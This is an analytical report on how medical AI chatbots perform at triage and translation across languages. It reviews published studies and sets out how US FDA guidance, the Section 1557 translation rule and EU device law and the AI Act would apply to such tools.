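Days after the launch, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Each case had 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and remarks such as a friend's reassurance that it was nothing serious. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. For the cases that three physicians had classed as clear emergencies, it chose a less urgent level in 33 of 64 answers (52%).

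That percentage was widely repeated, but it is based on only 64 answers about two patients, each described with and without test results. One has diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and ChatGPT Health got 27 of 32 answers right. The other is a man with asthma whose inhaler has failed four times, and 28 of 32 answers wrongly told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and ChatGPT Health missed none of them in 128 answers. Including those answers would lower the rate to 17%.

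The answer format may have contributed as well. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues examined this in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), using other models because they could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia. On an asthma case the researchers supplied, three of five models chose the emergency option in at most 24% of runs when they had to answer with a letter, and in every run when they could write freely. On the original four emergency cases, however, six models under-triaged less often with the original prompt (17%) than in free text (50%). All the free-text answers counted as under-triage recommended same-day care, which the four-level scale has no option for.

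The 52% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses. The asthma result still deserves attention, because the product noted a warning sign in the test results and then explained it away. The findings on suicide are harder to dismiss. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only the history, but in none of 16 when normal laboratory results were added. The answer format was the same in both sets. Across 14 such cases, the banner appeared in only four.

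The January test used a small model, GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI has since replaced. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk questions about breathing problems, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The two tests used different cases, so they do not measure improvement since January, but the newer result suggests that missed emergencies have become less common, though they still occur. Users will struggle to spot them. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots missed 23 emergencies and gave a high confidence rating each time.

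### Lay users outside English

The closest counterpart to the British study is *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople-large language model collaboration in China*, a trial that Huazhong University of Science and Technology completed in July 2025. It enrolled 6,360 people and compared the Chinese model DeepSeek with an ordinary search engine. The registration doesn't include the results. If people did better with DeepSeek, the British result might be partly due to the quality of what the control group could find online.

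*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports another Chinese trial, in which 2,113 people in 11 provinces used a chatbot, half of them after watching short lessons on how to use it. Those who had the lessons scored higher on understanding their health needs (2.95 against 2.34), although the gain was smaller in rural areas. Because everyone had the chatbot, the trial cannot show whether it was better than having none. The team also reports that every reply was safe and free of invented content, but across more than 21,000 conversational turns, that result probably reflects a lenient check.

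For Japanese, *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) found that GPT-4o mini recommended too little care in nearly 100% of urgent cases, often advising self-care. But the prompt told the model to behave as a lay person, and no lay people took part, so the result is weak evidence of what a Japanese user would be told and even weaker evidence of what they would do. None of these studies can show whether people using a chatbot in Hausa, Zulu or Thai make better decisions than they would without it.

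### The case for leaving general information alone

Many people who use chatbots this way cannot easily see a doctor. Li and colleagues cite 0.9 general practitioners per 10,000 people in Eastern Africa and 2.8 in China, against 12.8 in Western Europe. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) reports that, according to civil-society groups in India, people put off care because of its cost, and women may find it easier to raise sensitive questions with a chatbot than with their families. If a company had to seek approval in every country, with evidence in every language, it would presumably start with the rich markets and might never reach the small ones. OpenAI has already launched a health product without making it available in Europe.

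Supporters of this view can also point out that nobody licenses medical encyclopaedias or search engines. They have had some sympathy from officials. HMP Global's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health*, citing Reuters, reports that the head of the American regulator wanted to limit regulation of software for healthy lifestyles.

Under this position, a company that relies on an information label would still have to advertise its chatbot only as a source of information, so its advertising could not include stories about the chatbot catching a doctor's mistake. The company would also need to direct people with danger signs to emergency care available where they live. In the British study, one chatbot recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation. Ordinary consumer law could enforce much of this without requiring approval before launch.

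The access argument is much stronger for the ordinary chatbot than for the connected product, ChatGPT Health, which a woman in rural Kenya cannot use at all. The people with the fewest doctors need access most, but they often speak the languages in which models have done worst, so they have the least evidence that it is safe.

### The case for counting actual use

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that consumer chatbots serve as triage tools despite their disclaimers, and that they may warrant safety checks before sale like those for medical devices. At a minimum, they want outside evidence on how the chatbots handle emergencies before a wide launch. Bean and colleagues want tests with real users before launch. OpenAI is in a good position to foresee this use, since it counts more than 300 million people a week with health questions and sorts their conversations in enough detail to know where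 they take place.

A rule based on foreseeable use would need a threshold, such as the number of people who ask the product whether to seek care. Above that threshold, the maker would have to test the product on emergencies and with lay users in each major language, repeat the tests when it changed the model, and collect reports of harm. User testing can be inexpensive. The British participants cost about £2,900, at £2.25 each, though writing the scenarios took seven experienced doctors, and a new language would need local doctors. For languages it had not tested, the maker could display a notice saying so and let the product keep answering, which would avoid the cut-off that opponents fear.

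It is hard to decide where such a rule should stop. People foreseeably use search engines and general chatbots for every illness, so full device law would push a general model towards the highest risk category. A duty to test and report seems easier to justify on present evidence than a ban until approval, because the British study found that chatbots did not improve people's choices of care but did not clearly worsen them either.

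Regulating only the dedicated health product would be simpler, and might have looked workable in January, but even then it would have missed most of the health conversations of people who had the product. Since July, ChatGPT has also been able to use the same medical records in other conversations, such as when someone is planning a meal or a weekend away.

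## The United States: proposed tests of competence and a rule on machine translation

In the United States, whether a medical language model counts as a medical device depends partly on who reads its advice. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, but software that gives the same advice to patients stayed under device law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, is considering how to test products built on generative models. A civil-rights rule determines when a human must check a hospital's machine translations, and it applies whether or not the software is a device.

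### Advice for professionals

The FDA's current reading of the exemption is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January. Software falls outside device law if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and treatment guidelines.
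3. It makes recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Nurses count as professionals, as does anyone else whom a state or similar body licenses, registers or certifies to give care. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if the software offers a single recommendation when only one option makes clinical sense.

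Software loses the exemption when it is used for urgent decisions. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can be exempt from device rules, but the FDA would regulate the same tool if it predicted trouble in the next 24 hours. The agency's reason is automation bias, which gets worse when people have no time to think. Software that detects stroke or sepsis and alerts a clinician is also a device. At Penda, the red alerts recommending oxygen for a sick infant would probably have made AI Consult a device in the United States, although Kenya's regulator did not intervene.

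The fourth condition is hard for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that makers describe how they developed and tested the software, and show how its logic applied to the patient in question. A model can generate a reason for its advice, but that reason may not reflect how the model arrived at it. A tool that finds and displays a guideline passage gives the nurse something to check. The FDA also wants professionals to be able to judge whether the patients in the test data resemble their own. Its examples include sex and ethnicity but not language, though the phrase "relevant sub-groups" could cover language.

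Lawyers disagree about how much changed in January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift, while JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* describes a significant one. The JD Supra piece also reports that on 7 January the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The withdrawn guidance was the American version of the IMDRF document that the United States had told other regulators it applied. The FDA's 29 January guidance still refers readers to the international version, which could confuse manufacturers.

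Unlike the guidance, the statute is binding. It also allows the health secretary, after giving notice and taking comments, to end the exemption for a software function that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm.

### Two axes of risk

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI. The accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The paper contains 26 questions for the public. The fullest account of it is *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products cleared.

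The FDA suggests placing each function of a product on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts. It runs from giving information that does not direct the user, such as a heart-risk score, to giving advice that does, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting without supervision. The other axis measures what could happen if someone relied on a wrong output.

Advice can therefore rank high even if the software never acts. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid, but advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high. Fully autonomous software does not always rank highest either. Software that prescribes an antibiotic for a confirmed throat infection ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

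Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make a chatbot's advice less directive. The FDA would look at whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end with an instruction. Functions for patients may rank higher, since patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. A chatbot could not pass by sending everyone to the emergency department, because the FDA would also count unnecessary trips there as a harm.

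The grid resembles IMDRF's table of risk categories, but distinguishes software that acts under supervision from software that acts alone. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the grid does not specify whether a function is a device, how its regions correspond to the three American device classes, or how much evidence each region would require.

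### Testing a product like a trainee doctor

The FDA is considering a two-stage assessment for generative devices, with benchmarking followed by clinical confirmation. Medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors in a similar way. They can't test a doctor on every possible patient, so they examine a sample of skills and then watch the trainee at work.

Benchmarking would cover up to ten elements, grouped under safety, clinical proficiency and generalisability, with an extra element for software that plans and carries out tasks. The company would test the finished product in the form people will use. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, good results for the underlying model alone would probably not be enough, because the instructions, document search, safety filters and screen design all affect performance. A start-up, for example, would probably need more than GPT-5.4's Zulu score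 in HealMed to support its fever tool.

The FDA is aware that models may have seen public benchmark questions in training, that top scores may cluster together, and that the questions may not represent real patients. FDA scientists Garcia, Sidulova and Badano had already stressed in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) that testers need to understand the clinical task and how performance varies. One remedy under consideration is to have independent bodies hold secret test sets.

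A language model could grade the answers, but the FDA would expect it to be independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of the model inside it. HealMed's judge would therefore not qualify to grade devices that use OpenAI's own models. Even an independent judge's grades would need to be checked against clinicians' grades in each language.

The FDA lists five forms that clinical confirmation could take, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. Each has a rough counterpart among the studies in Africa and Britain.

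| Form of confirmation | What happens | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The product answers real past queries | Questions from Rwandan health workers |
| Shadow deployment | The product runs, but clinicians cannot see its output | AI Consult running silently for half of Penda's officers |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors use the product | British volunteers acting out scenarios, though without training |
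| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the output on real cases | Physicians reading Penda's notes |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow new patients | The randomised trial at Penda |

The Kano study gives a reason to question this order. Physicians who only read the notes were much more favourable than those who had examined the patients, so adjudication from notes may deserve less weight than its place above shadow deployment suggests. The FDA recognises that the clinician and the software may need to be tested together, which would show whether health workers ignore good advice, as they did in Kano.

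The FDA also hasn't decided what to compare a product with. The standard could be a panel of clinicians, a typical clinician, or the care a patient would get without the product, which may be none. Comparison with no care seems fair for a town that has no doctor at night. But a tool could pass that test with advice much worse than a nurse's, and a hospital could then buy it to spend less on nurses. The FDA could reduce this risk by approving the tool only for places without a clinician, though it would need a way to detect buyers who ignored the restriction.

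### Where language comes in

One of the ten elements is performance in subgroups, which Innolitics summarises as demographics, dialects, accents and levels of literacy. Another is whether people understand the product's answers, and a third is whether its advice stays the same when a question is reworded. These elements cover more than many existing tests, which use clean written questions in a standard form of each language.

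Innolitics' summary does not mention a separate score for each language. A company could test several English accents and claim to have covered the element, unless the FDA treated each language as a subgroup. A combined score for "speakers of other languages" would be little better, given how much results for Thai and Zulu differ in HealMed. It would be simpler to rely on the FDA's insistence on testing the product for its intended use. If the label includes Spanish, the company should run the tests in Spanish.

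The FDA is also concerned that a tool's performance may drift after sale as its patients change, according to the trade publication Digital Health Insights. If a clinic's new patients mostly speak Haitian Creole, the tool could perform worse there even though neither the model nor the software has changed.

### Models that someone else controls

Most manufacturers know little about how the model inside their product was made. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily send it a confidential "master file", which manufacturers could cite with permission. The file might describe the model's architecture, training data, known failures in health care and results by subgroup, and include a promise to give notice of updates. Applied Clinical Trials reports that a file would not authorise the model for any use, and that the manufacturer would still have to show that its product is safe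 and effective.

The promise of notice might be the most useful part of the file for the maker of the fever tool, which could then test a new model before patients used it. But the file is voluntary, and the FDA asks how to make such files useful when developers have limited incentive to disclose. A developer that earns most of its money from office workers and programmers may not provide one. Hospitals and manufacturers could press for a file when they negotiate contracts, although a small start-up has little bargaining power.

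### Less evidence before sale, more after

In what may be its most important proposal, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a product before sale if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Monitoring could mean repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after each change of model, having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and checking for drift. Software could do some of this, but the FDA asks who would then check the software.

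Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before sale tests only one version on one group of patients, and that its cost can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. The argument has some merit, since OpenAI had replaced the model used in the Penda trial by the time the trial appeared. Innolitics would itself benefit from the trade, because its customers are the companies that pay for the studies.

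The drawback is that the first patients take on more of the risk, and monitoring detects only the harms it is designed to detect. Reviewers reading conversations would see bad advice, but would rarely learn that a patient who got it died at home. Random sampling also works poorly for small groups. If 2% of users speak Vietnamese, a random sample of 500 conversations would contain about ten in Vietnamese. A manufacturer would have to sample each language separately to notice a problem in just one.

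A regulatory specialist in *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) recalls that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps. In her firm's experience, the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice.

### One clearance, with a fixed protocol inside

Reports conflict on whether the FDA has authorised any generative AI device. According to Innolitics, the agency cleared a language-model function from the company UpDoc on 23 December 2025. UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The model handles the conversation, a fixed protocol determines the medical content, and a clinician supervises.

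MedTech Dive, a trade outlet, reported after the discussion paper came out that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. This report and Innolitics's account of UpDoc's clearance could both be true if UpDoc was not yet selling the product, or if MedTech Dive did not count a model used only for conversation. Innolitics gives a date and a clearance number (K253281), so its account is probably right. The clearance is a narrow precedent and does not show that the FDA would clear a model that makes open-ended medical decisions.

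### A Spanish-language triage assistant for nurses

Suppose a hospital runs a telephone advice line where nurses type notes in Spanish while callers describe their symptoms. A language model suggests follow-up questions and then one of four levels of urgency, but the nurse makes the decision.

The tool meets the condition about professional users, but callers may be having a heart attack, so it is a device. A version that only sorted requests for routine appointments might be exempt. Under its guidance, the FDA similarly would not regulate a tool that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain, but would regulate one that does so for back pain after an accident.

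Its position on the grid depends on the design.

| Version | Independence | If the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Displays general information about chest pain | Non-directive | Less serious if the nurse knows the subject well |
| Recommends "emergency department now" or "see a doctor this week" | Directs action | Severe |
| Sends an ambulance once the nurse approves | Acts under supervision | Severe |
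| Gives the same recommendation straight to the caller | Directs action | Severe, with no nurse to catch the error |
| Decides alone whether to send an ambulance | Fully autonomous | Severe |

The hospital's version is in the second row. The FDA has not said exactly which tests that would require, but the ten elements might become something like this:

| Element | A test for the Spanish tool |
|---|---|
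| Recognising emergencies | Mild chest pain that gets worse during the call, scored for advice that is too cautious as well as too relaxed |
| Staying within its scope | A caller who begs for an opioid prescription |
| Admitting uncertainty | A caller who says *intoxicado*, which may mean food poisoning and has nothing necessarily to do with alcohol |
| Clinical knowledge | Current American guidance on fever in a newborn |
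| Gathering information | Whether it asks about pregnancy before settling on indigestion |
| Calculation | A child's dose when the mother gives the weight in pounds |
| Communication | Whether nurses understand the advice and can explain it to a caller who reads little |
| Robustness | The same complaint in different words and repeated ten times |
| Subgroups | Callers from Mexico, Puerto Rico and Guatemala, including some whose first language is Mayan |
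| Acting through other software | Whether it waits for approval before booking anything (only if it can book) |

For clinical confirmation, the company could run the tool silently on live calls and compare its recommendations with what later happened to the callers. Then it could show some nurses the output and test whether they make better decisions with it.

Testing a tool on real calls could require too many of them. If a tool misses none of *n* emergencies, the upper limit on its miss rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by *n*. Ruling out a miss rate above 5% therefore takes about 60 emergencies without a miss, and ruling out one above 1% takes about 300. If one call in 50 is an emergency, it would take about 15,000 calls to get 300 emergencies. Showing the same for callers from each of three countries would take 45,000. Actors could simulate many more emergencies at lower cost,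 but they might describe their symptoms more clearly than frightened people do. The FDA has asked for advice on how to set sample sizes. For rare languages, it will probably have to accept weaker evidence or leave the language off the label.

### More than 500 comments

The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with competing advice. They came from patients, care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

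The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the largest business lobby, supports the idea of two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. Without these, it argues, companies will describe similar products differently and reviewers will have no common standard. It also warns that sudden jumps in the requirements would encourage manufacturers to design products to avoid crossing a boundary instead of reducing risk. In its view, the grid should guide how much evidence a company collects and should not become an unofficial new classification. The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", because passing a set of tests does not mean that software has a doctor's general ability. It would prefer results for each task, including where the product fails. This is a good suggestion, and would help buyers as well as manufacturers.

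The Chamber's objection to treating patient-facing tools as riskier is less convincing. It argues that risk depends on how an output leads to a clinical decision, so preparing someone for a future appointment is much safer than telling them to change a dose today. That difference is real, but in the British experiment, people using a chatbot identified relevant conditions far less often than the chatbot did alone. A reasonable rule would presume a higher risk when patients use a tool without a clinician, and let the manufacturer rebut this with tests on lay users.

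Doctors' groups have other priorities. The American Medical Association (AMA) calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Technology companies are more likely to object to the demand, reported by Vaidya, that they be responsible for whether their devices work. Becker's *AMA outlines 4 AI policy priorities* reports that, in a separate statement to a Senate committee, the AMA asked that physicians be full partners from design to deployment and warned against duplicate rules.

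Patients' positions are clearer from an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices in use, which drew more than 100 comments. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on existing rules. If those views have not changed, the proposed trade could fail because companies would welcome the lighter review before sale but resist the monitoring expected in return.

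### Could the FDA enforce it?

The FDA has left open whether it already has the power to do all this or would need a new law. Lenz thinks the ideas for design and review before sale fit existing procedures, but those for monitoring may need new powers. Under current quality rules, a design change after a product's release triggers new checks, but a generative product can get worse without a design change, for instance because its users have changed.

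If the FDA cleared products on less evidence and a court later ruled that the agency could not require the monitoring, patients would have lost one protection without gaining the other. The FDA could reduce this risk by asking Congress first, or by accepting less evidence only where a manufacturer's obligations after sale are already enforceable.

According to Covington, the FDA approved its first plans for future software changes in 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised such plans. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 but took years to issue the main guidance. Formal policy on generative devices may be similarly slow, and in the meantime individual clearances like UpDoc's will set the standard in practice.

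### When a human must check the translation

Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which include most American hospitals. Its regulations require these programmes to take reasonable steps to serve people with limited English. Language help must be free, accurate and timely.

The provision on machine translation is in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the federal government's online code. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any one of three situations:

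- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care;
- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Most discharge instructions would meet at least one of these, since they tell a patient which drugs to take and when to come back, but a parking notice probably would not. The rule dates from May 2024 and was still in the code on 20 July 2026. The National Health Law Program (2025), an advocacy group, explains that unintentional discrimination counts too, so a hospital could not excuse itself by saying it had trusted the software.

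A patient who leaves the emergency department at two in the morning needs the instructions then, when there may be no translator on duty. McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility* reports that the health department wants critical translations reviewed "as soon as practicable". A hospital might take this as permission to hand over the machine translation and correct it in the morning, but a wrong dose could harm the patient overnight. It would be safer to have translators approve standard instructions in advance and to use a telephone interpreter for anything specific to the patient. According to the same letter, an employee who merely says they speak the language does not count as qualified.

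### How far to trust the machine now

The health department justified the rule with its review of earlier research. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'* quotes the department's conclusion that all the studies had found error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". Those studies predate the current models.

More recent evidence suggests that translation has improved a great deal, though unevenly. Reviewers changed little in HealMed's translations or in GPT-4o's translations from Kinyarwanda, but found GlobMed's Yoruba versions less accurate. None of these studies tested discharge instructions, so a hospital cannot use them to estimate how often its Spanish or Haitian Creole leaflets would be wrong.

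Even a low error rate can affect many patients. If one sentence in a hundred contains an error, and errors fall at random, about a third of 40-sentence leaflets will contain at least one. Most errors may be harmless, but a harmful one can be as short as a single word. In Spanish, *once* means eleven, so if a label leaves the "once" in "take once a day" untranslated, a patient could read it as an instruction to take eleven tablets.

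If the review were dropped for languages that machines translate well, hospitals could spend their translators' time on Yoruba or Haitian Creole, where patients probably need it more. But someone would first have to measure serious errors on real instructions, for each language and each version of the software. Requiring human review avoids that work, but it treats a good Spanish translation and a poor Yoruba one alike.

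The rule also has a gap for language models. It refers to an "underlying text" and "source documents", which suits a program that translates an English leaflet into Spanish. But a language model can write the Spanish leaflet directly from the patient's record, without an English version. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* concludes that the framework does not clearly include or exclude AI. A hospital could argue that the specific requirement for a translator does not cover such a leaflet, although it would still have a general duty to provide accurate help.

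Device law may not fill this gap. The FDA's guidance lists software that helps a professional assemble discharge papers as an example of an exempt product. If that software wrote in Spanish, a nurse who read only English could not review the papers before giving them to the patient.

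## The European Union: device law and the AI Act

The European Union has no exemption like the American one for software that advises professionals. A program that suggests a diagnosis or a next test for a particular patient normally counts as a medical device there, even if a nurse can check its reasoning. From August 2028 a second law, the AI Act, will add duties on data, human oversight and hospitals' use of such products. Neither law explicitly settles whether a company that supplies instructions in a language must also test its model's answers in that language.

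Suppose the start-up wants to sell its nurses' fever tool to clinics in Germany, Portugal and Latvia. HealMed covered German and Portuguese but not Latvian, which has fewer than two million native speakers.

### Rule 11 and the risk class

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 applies directly in every member state, so one certificate is enough to sell a product throughout the EU. It sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 11 covers software that provides "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes". Such software is in class IIa by default, in IIb if the decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

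A literal reading of the rule puts the fever tool in class III, because a nurse who misses meningitis may send home a child who then dies. The same is true of much medical advice. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, avoids this result by using IMDRF's grid. Software that drives care goes in class IIb if the patient's situation is critical and IIa if it is serious, which leaves class III for software that diagnoses or treats in critical situations. The guidance isn't binding, so a court could still follow the wording of the rule.

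On either reading, very little software that advises on individual patients stays in class I, where most manufacturers can declare conformity themselves.

### What the notified body examines

For devices in class IIa or higher, the start-up needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. An early shortage of these bodies delayed certification. By October 2025 there were 51, according to MedTech Dive.

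The notified body audits the company's quality management system and reviews its technical documentation. For class III, it reviews the documentation for every product, but for the lower classes it can review only a sample. A company with several class IIa tools could therefore sell one whose documentation the notified body has not yet reviewed in full.

The clinical evaluation must show that the tool is safe and performs as intended "under the normal conditions of the intended use of the device" (Article 61). The manufacturer decides how much evidence this requires and justifies the decision to the notified body. A class III device needs a clinical investigation with patients by default. For a class IIb device, the start-up may be able to rely on existing data and software tests, so whether anyone tries the tool on patients before it goes on sale could depend on how the disagreement over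 Rule 11 is resolved.

Annex I of the Regulation also requires software to have "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with its intended use. A developer can make a model more repeatable by switching off the randomness in its choice of words. Its answers can still change when two nurses describe the same child differently, or when the vendor replaces the model.

At least one generative product has been certified under the current rules. In 2025 the German company Validated Medical Information announced a class IIb certificate for Prof. Valmed, which uses a language model and a curated collection of medical documents to answer clinicians' questions. But manufacturers must publish a summary of their clinical evidence only for implants and class III devices, so a hospital in Riga that wanted to know how a class IIb product performed in Latvian would have to ask the company.

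### Latvian instructions and Latvian answers

Under Article 10 of the Medical Device Regulation, the label and instructions must be in an "official Union language(s) determined by the Member State". For the fever tool that means German, Portuguese and Latvian, though some states accept English for products that only professionals use. The EU's 24 official languages don't include Russian, which a large minority in Latvia speaks, or Turkish and Arabic, which many patients in Germany speak.

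The requirement applies to the information that comes with the device. That is enough for a thermometer, because its reading is the same whatever language the leaflet is in. Similarly, under Article 16, an importer or distributor that translates the manufacturer's information doesn't count as having modified the device, although it needs a quality system to keep the translation accurate. The start-up could cite this rule to argue that adding a Latvian leaflet requires no new tests.

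The better argument is that the clinical evaluation should cover nurses typing in Latvian, because this is part of the "normal conditions" of use if the start-up sells the tool to Latvian clinics. Printing "enter all questions in English" in the Latvian instructions wouldn't be enough, because manufacturers must also control the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a tired nurse typing in her own language. The start-up should therefore either test the answers in Latvian or make the software refuse Latvian questions.

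This duty is only implied, so a notified body might accept good German and Portuguese results instead. The gap between Thai and Zulu in HealMed is a reason not to accept them. Two notified bodies could easily disagree about this. In its *Proposal for a Regulation*, the EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and other groups, asks for harmonised practice to avoid such divergences. One sentence of guidance would be enough if it required the manufacturer to list the languages the tool accepts and give results for each.

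Such a rule would hurt small countries most. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 emergencies without a miss, so doing it in all 24 official languages would take about 7,200. The company could use written cases instead of patients, but Latvian clinicians would have to write or check the Latvian ones. It might instead decide not to sell in Latvia, which device law allows. Regulators could reduce that risk by accepting a smaller test for a small language in return for closer monitoring after sale.

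### When a device is also a high-risk AI system

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Medical Device Regulation is one of these laws, and it requires outside assessment of medical language models in class IIa or above, so those models are high-risk. Article 6(1) does not make a class I model high-risk.

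In July 2026 the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used only for purposes such as convenience or user assistance. This won't help the start-up, because its tool is the product itself. It may help a manufacturer whose larger device includes a chatbot that explains the menus, unless the chatbot's failure would endanger someone. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that, under Commission guidance, a product can be high-risk because of the ways it could realistically fail, whatever its stated purpose.

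A second route is the Act's Annex III, which lists sensitive uses of AI, including the triage of emergency patients. If an emergency department used the fever tool to decide which child to see first, the tool would fall under both lists.

### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk rules were originally due to reach medical devices in August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. It came into force on 27 July 2026. Mondaq reports that lawmakers had expected a deal in April but could not agree on the Annex I list.

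| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Applies in full to new products |
| Hospitals and makers must support their staff's AI literacy | Applies |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated text | Applies, since 2 December also to systems sold before August |
| High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as emergency triage | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
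| Revision of device law | Still a proposal |

The Omnibus requires a product on both lists to follow the assessment procedure in device law, but has no rule on which date applies to it. The maker of an emergency triage tool would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

If the start-up lawfully sells its tool before August 2028, the high-risk rules won't apply to the tool until its design changes significantly. Replacing the underlying model would probably be a significant change, since it can alter every answer. The exemption therefore gives manufacturers a reason to keep an old model after better ones appear. If the vendor replaces the model without notice, the start-up could lose the exemption without knowing it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but it is unclear whether a public hospital counts as a public authority.

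### Data for the place of use

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be relevant and "sufficiently representative". The data must also take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. This requirement comes closer to requiring local adaptation than anything in device law. For example, data from German hospitals might not suit a rural Latvian clinic where the laboratory tests are different and the nearest specialist is farther away.

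The Article doesn't mention language. A nurse's language is plausibly part of the "contextual" setting, but a company could argue that its data represent Latvian patients even though all the records are in English. Under Article 42, authorities presume that a system meets the requirement on setting if its maker trained and tested it on data from that setting. The start-up therefore has a legal incentive to test in Latvian, even if it is unclear whether it must.

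A bigger difficulty is that the start-up rents its model and so can't show that the training data were representative, although it can choose its own test cases. Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the start-up and the vendor to agree in writing on the information and technical access the start-up needs, and the Omnibus added fines for breaches. The American "master file" plan has a similar aim but lets the model's developer decline. In Europe, too, a large vendor could refuse to supply medical companies at all.

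To check whether the tool gives worse advice about children from an ethnic minority, the start-up may need to know which children belong to one. The Omnibus allows companies to use such sensitive data to find and correct bias if no other data will do and they meet the conditions in general data-protection law. It also adds its own conditions, including that no other party may receive the data. A company that runs its model on a vendor's servers would have to send the test cases there, so it may be unable to use this permission unless the vendor counts as acting on its behalf.

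### Oversight and the clinic's duties

Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". The nurse must be able to understand the tool's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override a suggestion and stop the system. The Article does not specify how many errors a nurse should catch.

This gap matters because health workers in the Kenyan and Nigerian studies often accepted harmful advice that they were free to reject. A maker could provide a warning and an override button and claim to have met Article 14. A notified body could ask for better evidence from a test in which nurses work through cases where some of the advice is deliberately wrong. The test should be in the language the nurses will work in, since they may find mistakes harder to spot in a second language.

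The clinic is the deployer and has its own duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions, monitor the tool, report serious incidents and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Competence presumably includes reading the language of the answers well, but this isn't explicit in the Article.

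The duty to follow the instructions would give a list of tested languages some legal force. If the instructions limited the tool to Latvian and German, a clinic that used it in Russian would breach that duty. Without such a list, the clinic could reasonably assume that any language the tool answers in is allowed.

The duty to tell patients about the system is narrower because it covers only the uses in Annex III. A family would have to be told about AI in emergency triage, but this Article would not require telling them about the same tool in an ordinary appointment.

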